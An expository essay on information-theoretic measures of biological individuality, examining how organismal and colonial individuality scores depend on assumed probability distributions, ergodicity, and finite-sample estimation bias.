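# How information measures of individuality depend on the assumed probability model

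## What do information measures of individuality compute?

Biologists do not agree on what an individual is. A human body holds roughly as many microbes as human cells, most worker ants in many species never reproduce, and a virus can replicate only with the machinery of a cell it has entered. Some theories define an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future, rather than by its membranes, genes or reproduction. An individuality measure uses information theory to quantify the degree to which a candidate system carries its own information forward in time. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) sets out three such measures. Under this approach, individuality can come in degrees, and individuals can nest inside one another or lack clear physical edges, as with microbial mats or technological systems.

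All of these measures are functions of probabilities, and it is not obvious where the probabilities come from. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory, Shannon could start from a set of possible messages, because a telephone line has to work for every message a customer might send. An oak tree or an ant colony, however, has only one history, and nobody has a record of the others it might have had.

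Suppose someone glued a coin to a table, heads up, a year ago. If an observer assigns a probability of one half to each face, the coin carries one bit of information from each minute to the next, but if the observer assigns a probability of one to heads, it carries none. Only the assumed probabilities differ between the two calculations.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable S with possible values s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

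H(S) = −Σ P(sᵢ) log₂ P(sᵢ),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has zero, since anyone can predict the next toss. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives a consistent total when one breaks a choice into stages.

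Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the face a coin shows now and S′ the face it shows a minute later. Then

I(S′;S) = H(S′) − H(S′|S),

where H(S′|S), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about S′ that remains for someone who knows S. Suppose a machine turns the coin over with probability 0.1 each minute, and both faces are equally likely now. They are then equally likely a minute later, so H(S′) is one bit. Someone who has seen the present face still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, as with the weighted coin. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the machine tossed the coin afresh each minute, the figure would be zero.

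Now put a second coin, E, on the table. Conditional mutual information is what the first coin's present face adds for someone who has already seen the second coin:

I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

One might expect this to be smaller than the plain mutual information, since the second coin has already used up some of the uncertainty. It can be larger. Suppose the machine looks at the second coin each minute, leaves the first coin alone if the second shows heads, and turns the first coin over if the second shows tails. Let all four combinations of faces be equally likely. Seeing only the first coin is no help in predicting its next face, and neither is seeing only the second, but anyone who sees both can predict it with certainty. So I(S′;S) is zero and I(S′;S|E) is one bit. (Logicians call this rule exclusive or, XOR.)

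### From measurements to three measures

Krakauer and colleagues start from measurements over time, such as chemical concentrations, the abundance of cell types, or the firing rates of neurons. A researcher first coarse-grains them, which means sorting fine readings into a few broad states, and then assigns some variables to a candidate system S and the rest to its environment E. Each split is a hypothesis, and the aim is to find out which ones are worth keeping. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways of dividing n variables between system and environment, or 1,022 for ten variables. The environment includes only the variables left out of the system. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the formalism to population models, the system is a handful of species and the environment is the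 total population of all the other species, with no variables for soil or weather.

The researcher also has to choose a time step. Krakauer and colleagues call this choice critical because the regularities that the measures depend on are unlikely to appear over very short or very long intervals.

The two mechanisms are the conditional probabilities of the next state given the present states of system and environment. The first, φ(e,s;s′), is the probability that the system moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the environment is in state e. The second, ψ(s,e;e′), is the probability that the environment moves to state e′ given the same present states. Both are tables. For the XOR machine, φ has four rows, one for each pair of faces, and every entry is zero or one. If someone tosses the second coin again each minute, every entry of ψ is one half.

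The last ingredient is a starting distribution μ(s,e), which gives the probability of each pair of states at the first step. Together the three fix the probability of every possible history:

P(s₁,e₁,…,sₙ,eₙ) = μ(s₁,e₁) · φ(e₁,s₁;s₂) ψ(s₁,e₁;e₂) · … · φ(eₙ₋₁,sₙ₋₁;sₙ) ψ(sₙ₋₁,eₙ₋₁;eₙ).

Suppose the first coin shows heads, heads, tails over three minutes while the second shows heads, tails, heads. If μ assigns probability ¼ to each starting pair, this history has probability ¼ × 1 × ½ × 1 × ½, or 1/16. In the formula, the probabilities for each step depend only on the present pair of states, so anything older that matters has to be part of S or E.

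From here the measures follow by arithmetic. The total predictability of the system's next state is I(S,E;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S,E). A standard identity, the chain rule, breaks this total into two pieces, and it does so in two ways depending on which variable comes first:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

In the first line the system gets credit for everything its present state can predict, and the environment gets what is left over. In the second line the environment goes first. Krakauer and colleagues take three of the four terms as measures:

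- A* = I(S′;S), organismal individuality
- A = I(S′;S|E), colonial individuality
- nC = I(S′;E|S), environmental determination

A few two-coin cases show how the terms behave. The values are in bits, and each face of each coin has probability one half.

| Rule for the first coin | Present faces of the two coins | A* | nC | A | I(S′;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
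| Copies the second coin | independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns over if the second coin shows tails | independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays as it is | always match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the second coin | always match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, A* + nC equals A + I(S′;E), which follows from the chain rule. In the third row, the XOR machine, A exceeds A*.

### What each measure is meant to detect

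A* is meant for organisms in the ordinary sense. A well-adapted animal holds private information, as well as much information about its surroundings that it gained through evolution and learning. A* counts both, because both help predict the animal's next state from its present one. Krakauer and colleagues expect A* to be high when a system largely controls its environment.

The review *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes colonial individuality, A, as the information a system's past provides about its future beyond what observations of the environment provide. The measure is intended for aggregations such as microbial colonies, which hold little information about their surroundings and persist through constant exchange with them.

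nC picks out cases in which outside conditions do most of the work. The standard example is a vortex in a fluid, which persists because of a temperature gradient that the vortex did not make. When nC is zero, Krakauer and colleagues call the system informationally closed. They add in one place that closure does not require causal independence, and in another that a system with minimal nC is "completely insensitive to the environment". The last row of the table fits the first remark and contradicts the second. There the first coin does nothing except copy the second, yet nC is zero, because the two already match and the second coin has nothing new to add.

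To show the measures at work, Krakauer and colleagues use a model barely larger than the coins. System and environment each have two states, +1 and −1, and the system's mechanism is

p(s′|s,e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse)]).

α sets how strongly the system follows its own present state, β how strongly it follows the environment, and γ how strongly it responds to the combination of the two, while δ is a constant bias towards one state. With α = 1 and the other parameters at zero, the system keeps its state with probability 0.88. When γ is zero, A and A* are easiest to detect at high α and β, but they cannot be distinguished there. They become distinguishable as γ grows. Colonial individuality is then clearest where α and β are low, and organismal individuality remains detectable only where α is high.

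In the limiting case where the system just copies the environment's present state, A* and nC depend on how the environment behaves. If the environment is pure noise, A* is zero and nC is one bit. If the environment instead keeps its state about 98 per cent of the time, with both states equally frequent, A* rises to 0.87 bits and nC falls to 0.13, although the system's mechanism is unchanged. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this kind of shift as adaptation, with the environment's information now internal to the system. That interpretation fits an animal that has learned its habitat, but it overstates what a copying device does when its environment happens to change slowly, and A* does not distinguish the two cases.

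A* and A cannot identify an individual's boundary on their own, because both stay the same or grow as variables are added. The largest candidate therefore always scores at least as high as any smaller one inside it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest penalizing size, but leave the penalty for later work. The ecosystem study *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes an individual as a subset that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and that would become less predictable if anything were added. Raw A* can never meet the second condition, so a search of this kind has to correct for the number of variables, and the researcher has to choose how.

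### The earlier measure of autonomy

Colonial individuality has an ancestor. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, wanted a number for how far a system determines itself, and proposed the mutual information between its consecutive states conditional on the history of its environment. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the measure with an explicit length of history m. In the notation used so far it is

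Aₘ = I(Sₜ; Sₜ₋₁ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ).

With m = 1 this is A. A longer history matters when a system stores what the environment did to it earlier. For example, if a device only records the last two tosses of a fair coin, its present record and its next record always have one toss in common, so A₁ is one bit and the device looks partly self-determining. Conditioning on two past tosses instead of one reduces the value to zero, since everything in the device came from the coin. Albantakis leaves open whether such memory should count towards autonomy or against it, and the choice of m amounts to an answer.

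Bertschinger and colleagues say their proposal works when the system cannot influence its environment at all and the two do not interact synergetically, as they do under the XOR rule. (An earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues gave only the first condition.) When the system has full control over its environment, they recommend dropping the environment's history and using the plain mutual information between consecutive states, which is A*. Conditioning on that history would take away credit for something the system did, such as an animal building its own burrow.

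Most real cases lie between these extremes, with influence running both ways, and the observed correlations do not settle the matter. The last two rows of the table give the simplest example. The coin that stays put and the coin that copies its neighbour have the same values on every measure, because in both cases the coin and its neighbour always match, so an observer cannot tell which rule is in force. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure for cases where the researcher already knows how system and environment interact. Their analysis also led them to question the "seemingly innocent" split between system and environment they had started with. To explore this question further, they tried the measure on simple automata, on an agent moving through space, and on gliders, the small travelling patterns in the Game of Life.

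A later technique, partial information decomposition, splits I(S,E;S′) into information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, information the two share, and synergistic information available only from both together. A* is the system's unique information plus the shared information, and A is the system's unique information plus the synergistic information. Researchers still dispute how to calculate the four parts, but this does not affect A*, A and nC, which can be calculated directly from the joint probabilities.

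### Where the probabilities enter

Four terms from the theory of random processes help specify what these joint probabilities describe. An ensemble is the collection of possible histories, real or imagined, over which probabilities are defined. A run is one actual history of one system. A process is stationary if shifting it in time does not change its statistics. A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability one, its averages over one long run equal its averages over the ensemble. A coin tossed once and then glued down is stationary but not ergodic, because each run contains only one of the two faces in the ensemble.

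Shannon said explicitly that his theory deals with ensembles, not particular signals. Anyone who applies it to a particular organism therefore has to supply an ensemble. In the formalism of Krakauer and colleagues, the probabilities enter at three points.

One is the starting distribution μ, which has to come from outside the formalism because the formalism works with any μ. The mechanisms then transform μ, so the distribution over present states generally changes from one step to the next, and A* can change with it. The reference distribution is the one used in a given calculation, whether μ or a later distribution. It stays the same at every step of a stationary process but changes in an embryo or a growing colony, so a researcher who reports a single value of A* for either has picked a moment or averaged over many. As the glued coin example showed, the choice of reference distribution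 can move the result from zero to the maximum.

The mechanisms are probabilities too. φ has a row for every combination of system and environment states, including combinations that never occur. Krakauer and colleagues show that φ and ψ can be recovered from the distribution of the whole process, but only for combinations with a probability above zero. For example, if a coin has always shown heads, we cannot tell from its history what it would do after tails. Where the entries lie between zero and one, some of the chance may be in the world, and some appears only because the coarse-graining discarded details that would have made the next state predictable.

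In practice, researchers have to estimate μ, φ or ψ from a time series, usually by counting how often each state follows each other state and treating the frequencies as probabilities. This treats successive moments of one run as repeated draws from one fixed set of probabilities. It also takes a great deal of data. Ten two-valued variables have 1,024 joint states and more than a million possible transitions between them, most of which a short record will never contain. Albantakis computed measures of this kind for small simulated agents that had evolved to solve a navigation task. She points out that the values depend on how accurately one samples the distributions and on the task in which one observes the agent, and concludes that they are not intrinsic properties of the agent. Sampling is harder for a living system such as an ant colony, which researchers can't restart as they can a simulation.

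## How much do the results change when only the probabilities change?

The XOR machine is a clean test case because its rule involves no chance. If the two coins' faces are written as 0 and 1, the rule is S′ = S XOR E, so S turns over only when E shows 1. Suppose S is equally likely to show either face, and someone tosses E each minute. E may be weighted, and it shows 1 with probability p regardless of what happened before. Changing p does not change the machine.

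Four entropies are enough to calculate the three measures. H(S′) is one bit for every p, because a fair coin stays fair whether or not the machine turns it over. H(S′|S) is the entropy of a coin with weight p, because someone who has seen only S doesn't know whether the machine will turn it over. H(S′|E) is one bit, because someone who has seen only E knows whether S will turn over but not which face it starts from. H(S′|S,E) is zero, because S and E together determine S′. The measures are A* = H(S′) − H(S′|S), nC = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E), and A = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E).

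| p | H(S′) | H(S′\|S) | H(S′\|E) | H(S′\|S,E) | A* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By Krakauer and colleagues' interpretation of the measures, the coin at p = 0.5 has no organismal individuality, and its environment contributes as much as it can. At p = 0.1, the coin's organismal individuality is slightly greater than the environment's contribution. At p = 0, the coin is informationally closed and has the highest organismal individuality possible for a two-state system, but the machine would still turn it over if E were 1. Two of the three measures therefore vary across their whole range while the mechanism stays fixed.

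Colonial individuality, A, is one bit in every row because it doesn't change with p, but it does depend on the odds assumed for S. If S showed 1 with probability 0.9, independently of E, A would be 0.469 bits in every row. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, there is good reason to treat S as fair, because the random turns push it towards even odds however it starts. At p = 0, the coin never turns and a single run shows only one face, so the even odds need another justification, as they did for the coin glued to the table.

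### What an observer already knows

Suppose E is a fair coin and, in one particular minute, one person has seen neither coin, one has seen only S, one has seen only E, and one has seen both. Each person bases their reference distribution on what they know.

| Coins the observer has seen | A* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

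Someone who has seen both coins can work out S′ with certainty, so for them H(S′) and every measure are zero. The same holds for any deterministic rule. In a deterministic system H(S′|S,E) is zero, so A* and nC add up to H(S′), and A cannot exceed H(S′). H(S′) cannot exceed H(S,E), the uncertainty about the present pair of states. The rule determines how that uncertainty divides among the measures but does not add to it. A deterministic system in a known state therefore has positive individuality only relative to uncertainty that the calculation introduces from outside the system.

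A known pair of states gives zero even when the rules are noisy, because a variable with only one possible value shares no information with anything. But chance in the mechanism restores the uncertainty later. Suppose the observer who has seen both coins looks away while someone tosses E again. A minute later she can still work out S but not E, and the values of A*, nC and A are 0, 1 and 0. After another minute she knows neither coin, and the values are back to 0, 1 and 1. If E also followed a deterministic rule, she could go on calculating both coins forever, and all three measures would stay at zero.

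One could reply that the reference distribution should not include what an observer happens to have seen. Mutual information compares cases, and fixing the state leaves only one. *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments* (2021), which simulates populations of genetic sequences, argues similarly that asking how much information organisms hold about their environments makes sense for organisms in a given evolutionary context, but not for a single organism. This seems right, and it is a fair objection to using a single observation as the reference distribution. It also implies that somebody has to specify the collection of cases, because the rule does not include one.

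Researchers often take the cases from the states that a system visits. Albantakis did so for her simulated agents, whose internal rules are deterministic. Across the 97 agents that completed every training path, A* had a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the agent's states, so for these agents it was close to a measure of how varied their activity was during the task. Average A* also differed between the three versions of the task, but each version had its own evolved agents, so those differences combine the effects of the task and the agents' wiring.

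A simpler system allows a cleaner comparison. Ten cells in a ring each show 0 or 1, and every cell copies its left-hand neighbour at each step, so the starting pattern travels round the ring forever. Suppose we try three starting patterns, keeping the rule the same and recording the same cell for 200 steps each time. If we treat the observed frequencies in each record as probabilities, the cell's A* is zero when the ring starts with all zeros, one bit when zeros and ones alternate, and about 0.28 bits when five zeros are followed by five ones.

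Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, ran this kind of test on all 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cases where each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. They used ten cells, ran each rule for 200 steps from every possible starting pattern, and calculated the mutual information between one cell's consecutive states. The starting pattern mattered much less for some rules than for others, where it was crucial and a figure from a single start could mislead badly. Researchers therefore can't assume the problem is large or small without checking the particular mechanism.

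### Giving the environment a memory

In the XOR example, p controls how often the environment is in each state. The two-state model of Krakauer and colleagues has a random environment and a slowly changing one. Both spend half their time in each state, so they differ only in memory. The parameter α_E, which sets how strongly the environment follows its present state, is 0 for the random environment and 2 for the slowly changing one.

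The shift from nC to A* also occurs in systems that don't copy their environment perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues compare the two environments across a range of system parameters and find the shift where the system responds strongly to the environment (high |β|) and only weakly to combinations of system and environment states (low γ). A is also low there.

Three simple settings, each with one of the system's parameters at 1 and the others at zero, show which systems the change affects. Krakauer and colleagues do not state which reference distribution they used. The values below use the stationary distribution, which this model approaches from any starting point.

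| What the system follows | Environment | A* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own state (α = 1) | random | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Its own state (α = 1) | with memory | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The environment (β = 1) | random | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| The environment (β = 1) | with memory | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0 |
| The combination (γ = 1) | random | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The combination (γ = 1) | with memory | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

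Only the system that follows its environment is affected. Its next state is exactly as predictable as before, at 0.47 bits in total, but about half of that moves from nC to A*. This is because the system's present state is a rough copy of the environment's state one step ago. If the environment rarely changes, that copy is also a fairly good predictor of the environment's current state, and so of the system's next state.

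The calculation for a single step does not use the environment's rule, ψ. A*, nC and A depend on the system's rule φ and the reference distribution, so the environment's memory can affect them only by changing which pairs of states tend to occur together. If all four pairs were equally likely in the reference distribution, the system with β = 1 would have an A* of zero in both environments. The shift appears only once the system has had time to pick up the environment's state. The comparison therefore demonstrates a change in the reference distribution, which here has a physical cause.

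The system that follows the combination is a noisy relative of the XOR machine, and its values stay the same when the environment has memory, which can look odd. In the environment with memory, the noiseless XOR machine's coin stays on one face for about 56 minutes on average, then alternates between its faces for about as long, and so on. Someone who knew the last two states could predict the next one 98 per cent of the time, yet A* is zero because it uses only the present state. An earlier version of the theory by Krakauer and colleagues has a separate quantity for what the previous state adds to the present one, I(Sₙ₊₁;Sₙ₋₁|Sₙ), which is 0.87 bits for this coin. They treat it as a sign that the system is not a sufficient predictor of its own future, rather than as part of its individuality.

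### Environmental fact or modeller's choice?

These results could mean that individuality depends on real statistics of the environment, as a camel's chances of survival depend on the climate. Or the statistics may belong to the model, and a different modeller could have used others.

The XOR machine gives the factual reading some support. Suppose somebody leaves a one-bit message in the first coin and returns a minute later. The message is intact nine times in ten if E really shows 1 a tenth of the time, but if E is fair, it is useless to anyone who has not also seen E. This difference does not depend on the observer, and A* tracks it. It also fits the view of Krakauer and colleagues that the shift towards A* is adaptation.

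Yang and colleagues regard the same dependence as a defect. They want to measure how flexibly a living system can respond to its environment. They argue that this ability does not vary with time or state, so its measure should depend only on the mechanism. Mutual information also depends on the starting conditions and, for a system that has not settled down, on how long it has been running. The XOR table shows that I(S′;S) is a poor measure of this ability, but that doesn't make it a poor measure of individuality. The amount of information a system carries forward in its actual conditions is a different property from what it could do across many conditions, and anyone proposing a theory of individuality has to decide which one the theory is about.

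Even on the factual reading, the modeller still has to decide what counts as known. Suppose E is a fair coin by day and always shows 0 by night, with day and night equally long. One researcher treats them separately. By day A* is 0 and nC is 1, and by night A* is 1 and nC is 0, so both measures average 0.5. Another researcher pools the whole record, in which E shows 1 a quarter of the time, and gets an A* of 0.19 and an nC of 0.81. The researchers agree about every toss but disagree about whether the time of day should count as known, which can't be settled from the record.

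Biologists face a similar choice when they ask how specific a cause is, meaning how finely differences in the cause produce differences in its effect. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues proposed an information measure of this and showed that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. For a gene, the distribution could cover every possible variant, only those found in one population, or only those that count as biologically normal. The frequencies in the population are a matter of fact, but whether they are the right ones to use depends on if the biologist wants to explain why members of that population differ from one another or what the gene is capable of.

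## What can one recorded history reveal?

Suppose someone checks a coin once a minute and writes down 0001110001110. The thirteen entries give twelve steps from one entry to the next. Four steps go from 0 to 0, four from 1 to 1, two from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Dividing these counts by twelve gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both faces are then equally likely a minute later, so H(S′) is one bit. Someone who knows the present face can guess the next one correctly two times in three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The estimate of A* is the difference, 0.082 bits. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it uses observed frequencies in place of the probabilities in the formula.

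The coin follows a pattern, showing each face for three minutes at a time, so anyone who knew its last three faces could predict the next with certainty. The estimate misses this pattern because it uses only the present face. *Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing*, a review of information theory for neural data, warns that an analysis will almost inevitably miscount information if its "present state" leaves out any relevant part of the past.

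### What entitles a researcher to count

Ideally, a researcher would count over many copies of the system at the same moment, rather than over successive minutes of one copy. This is possible in simulations but often impossible for brains and other complex physical systems, and *Bits from brains* describes three substitutes. An experimenter can repeat part of the process, such as by presenting the same stimulus many times. If the process has a regular cycle, the researcher can compare each moment only with the same phase of other cycles. For the coin that turns over only by day, this would mean comparing noon with noon. Otherwise, the researcher assumes that the process is stationary and pools the whole record, which gives wrong estimates if the statistics drift, as they do in a growing embryo.

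Pooling also requires a reason to think that the frequencies will settle on the right values. The ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931, provides one. In a stationary process, the fraction of the time that a run shows any given finite pattern converges to a limit, with probability one. If the process is also ergodic, the limit is the same for practically every run and equals the pattern's probability in the ensemble. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, apply this to information measures. Entropy is the average of −log₂ of an outcome's probability. One can take that average over time or over the ensemble, and the two results agree if the process is stationary and ergodic. The same is true of mutual information. For a system with finitely many states, A* depends only on how often each pair of consecutive states occurs, so a long enough run of a stationary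 ergodic system gives the right A*.

However, no fixed length of history is long enough for every process. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, stresses that frequencies can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when the process is stationary and ergodic. These two assumptions alone therefore cannot bound the error of a calculation after a given number of steps.

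Counts from a long record also reveal little about the system's starting distribution, μ. A Markov chain is a process in which only the present state affects the next one. If it has finitely many states and can get from any of them to any other, its long-run frequencies don't depend on μ. Counting over a long record therefore estimates the chain's long-run distribution, and a researcher who wants to estimate A* at the system's birth needs to observe many births.

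### When one run differs from the ensemble

According to the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic ones. A non-ergodic process behaves as if one of these were chosen at random before the recording began and then followed forever. Ryabko notes that anyone observing a stationary process is therefore observing a stationary ergodic one. A long recording can identify the chosen process, but it gives no information about the others or their probabilities.

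Suppose a memory cell's single bit never changes, and half the copies of the cell hold 0 and half hold 1. As with the coin glued to the table, A* is one bit over this ensemble but zero when a researcher estimates it from the record of one cell. The estimate is zero even though the bit persists perfectly and the theory is meant to detect persistence.

A single run gives a frozen cell a score of zero, which can be defended on the ground that a state that never varies registers nothing, but it gives an almost frozen cell nearly one bit. Ryabko uses a two-state chain that changes state with a small probability ε at each step to show where statistical tests break down. For every ε above zero the chain is stationary and ergodic, so an endless run gives the same A* as the ensemble, which is one bit minus the entropy of a coin with weight ε. With ε at one in a million, A* is 0.99998 bits. A* approaches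 one bit as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0 a single run gives zero. I(S′;S) over the ensemble makes no such jump.

The same problem affects systems that are almost frozen, because real records are finite. If a cell changes with probability one in a million each minute, a year's record has a 59 per cent chance of containing no change, in which case the estimate is zero although the true value is 0.99998 bits. If a change does occur, the estimate depends heavily on when. In a record of 1,000 steps, a single change halfway through gives an estimate of 0.99 bits, while a single change ten steps before the end gives 0.08 bits.

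A coin of unknown bias shows a milder form of the discrepancy. Suppose each coin has a fixed probability p of landing 1, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The calculation is the same whether this uniform prior describes the output of a coin factory or only an observer's ignorance. The probability that two tosses of one coin both land 1 is the average of p², which is 1/3. The probability of two 0s is also 1/3, and each mixed outcome has probability 1/6. These are the four probabilities from the opening record, so the mutual information between the two tosses, I(X₁;X₂), is again 0.082 bits. But the first toss helps predict the second only for someone who doesn't know the coin's bias. The tosses of any particular coin are independent, so the mutual information along a single run is zero.

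Pooling different systems can also reduce the measured information to zero. Suppose half the coins in a collection turn over with probability 0.1 each minute and the other half with probability 0.9. A* calculated from a long record of any one coin is 0.53 bits, because the coin's present face predicts its next one well. Someone who doesn't know which half a coin belongs to must give it an even chance of turning over, so A* over the ensemble is zero.

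| System | A* from one long run | A* over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Bit that never changes, half the copies at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin of unknown fixed bias, uniform prior | 0 | 0.082 |
| Half the coins turn over with probability 0.1, half with 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 |

Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, give an identity that accounts for all three rows. Let Θ stand for whatever the lottery picked, such as the bias of the coin. Then

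I(past;future) = I(past;future|Θ) + I(past;future;Θ).

The first term on the right is the information between past and future once Θ is known, averaged over the lottery. This is the ergodic contribution, and a single run can reveal at least its own share of it. The second term comes from not knowing Θ. The two terms are 0 and 1 for the frozen bit, 0 and 0.082 for the unknown coin, and 0.53 and −0.53 for the mixed collection. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the second term can be negative.

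The gap widens as the observed past gets longer. Someone who has seen thousands of tosses of the unknown coin knows its bias almost exactly, but still has an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next toss. The long past therefore provides 0.28 bits of information about that toss, compared with 0.082 bits from a single past toss. If the future is also a long block of tosses, the information shared between the two blocks has no upper limit, even though each individual coin has no memory. Crutchfield and Marzen derive its growth as (K/2) log[MN/(M+N)] for M past and N future tosses, where K is the number of unknown parameters. With one unknown bias, each doubling of both blocks adds about half a bit.

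In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby found that the information between past and future can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a power law, and they proposed the growing part as a measure of the complexity of the underlying dynamics. Crutchfield and Marzen reply that for processes like the unknown coin, the growth comes from selecting a bias and holding it fixed when building the ensemble, and is not a general principle of learning. Their reply seems right for a theory of individuality, since it would be odd to say that a memoryless coin becomes more and more individual because the person watching it is learning its bias.

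*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) concludes that an observer can be guaranteed full knowledge of a non-ergodic process only by seeing repeated, independent sequences from it. Watching the same coin for longer is therefore not enough. For an ant colony, the repeated sequences would have to come from other colonies, and the biologist has to decide which of those count as repetitions of this one.

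### Short records inflate the measures

A plug-in estimate of mutual information from a short record tends to be too high, even when the run and the ensemble agree in the long term. If two variables are independent, their true mutual information is zero. The estimate can't be negative, so any chance association in the counts pushes it above zero.

For independent variables with r and c states, and N independent pairs of observations, the average excess is about

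(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The formula follows from a standard result about tables of counts. The estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean equals its degrees of freedom, (r − 1)(c − 1). With ten states each and 500 observations, the excess is 0.117 bits. With two states each and twelve observations it is 0.06 bits, so the 0.082 bits from the opening record is very weak evidence of dependence.

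The excess grows fast with the size of the system. Ten two-valued variables have 1,024 joint states. If the system visits them all about equally often, bringing the excess in A* below 0.1 bits would take about 7.5 million observations, or fourteen years at one reading a minute. The formula fails when the data are very sparse. If a system has so many states that none repeats in 500 steps, each present state in the record has exactly one successor, so the estimate of H(S′|S) is zero and A* comes out at log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, even if the system is pure noise.

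A finite record also inflates the measures unequally. Estimating A = I(S′;S|E) requires a separate table of counts for each state of the environment, and each table adds to the overestimate. With ten system states, ten environmental states and 5,000 observations, the overestimate is about 0.012 bits for A* and 0.12 bits for A. A researcher who compares the two without correcting for this may conclude that a system is more colonial than organismal when the difference comes only from estimation error.

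*Bits from brains* recommends testing estimates against surrogate data, which are data altered to destroy the dependence being tested. To test A*, one can shuffle the record to pair present and next states at random, recalculate the estimate, and repeat this many times. If the original estimate is well above nearly all the shuffled ones, chance unevenness probably doesn't explain it. Shuffling works when testing for any memory at all, but it is too lenient when testing for a link between system and environment if both change slowly. Two unrelated slow series can easily rise and fall together for a while, and shuffling removes the slowness along with any link. Shifting one series in time relative to the other keeps the slowness.

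The correct way to shuffle data for a control also depends on the ensemble. Suppose a researcher pools pairs of tosses from thousands of coins with different biases and finds 0.082 bits of mutual information between the two tosses. If she shuffles the tosses across coins, the figure falls to nearly zero, so the original result looks like a real effect. If she shuffles only within each coin, the two tosses in a pair still share a bias and the figure stays at 0.082, so the original result shows no effect beyond the control.

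### A ceiling on guaranteed information

Corrections and controls can make an estimate plausible, but for complex systems there is a limit to how much information anyone can certify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N independent samples of a pair of variables and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. They require the bound to be correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that with 50 or more samples, whatever the true distribution, such a method will return a value no higher than 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

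The proof constructs a second distribution that keeps the most common states of the true one and replaces all the rare states with a limited number of equally rare ones. In a sample of size N, a rare state almost never appears twice under either distribution, so the samples look alike, even though the second distribution has much lower entropy. A method that must be right about every distribution therefore can't report a large value, because the sample could have come from the second distribution.

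For 500 samples the ceiling is about 25 bits. This doesn't matter for a coin, whose A* can't exceed one bit, but it does for large systems. Suppose a system has 100 two-valued parts that each keep their state from one step to the next, and each part is equally likely to be in either state, independently of the rest. The system's A* is then 100 bits, and certifying that figure without assumptions about the distribution would take at least 90 trillion independent samples. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends this kind of limit to f-mutual information, a family of measures that includes Shannon mutual information.

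The limit depends on the condition "for every possible distribution." McAllester and Stratos point out that stronger assumptions, such as a small number of possible states, can avoid it. Someone who knows that the 100 parts work independently could estimate each part's A* separately and add up the results, without needing trillions of samples. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator, the difference of two entropy estimates, which performed well in their experiments but has no guarantee. The theorem also concerns independent samples, whereas successive states of one run usually depend on each other.

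### Using the whole past

A* accounts only for the previous state, so it can miss information from further back. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next state that remains when the entire past is known. Subtracting it from H(S′) gives all the information the past provides about the next state, without requiring a choice of how many steps to include. If the coin in the opening record continues its pattern of three minutes on each face forever, A* stays at 0.082 bits, but the entropy rate is zero and the whole past provides one bit.

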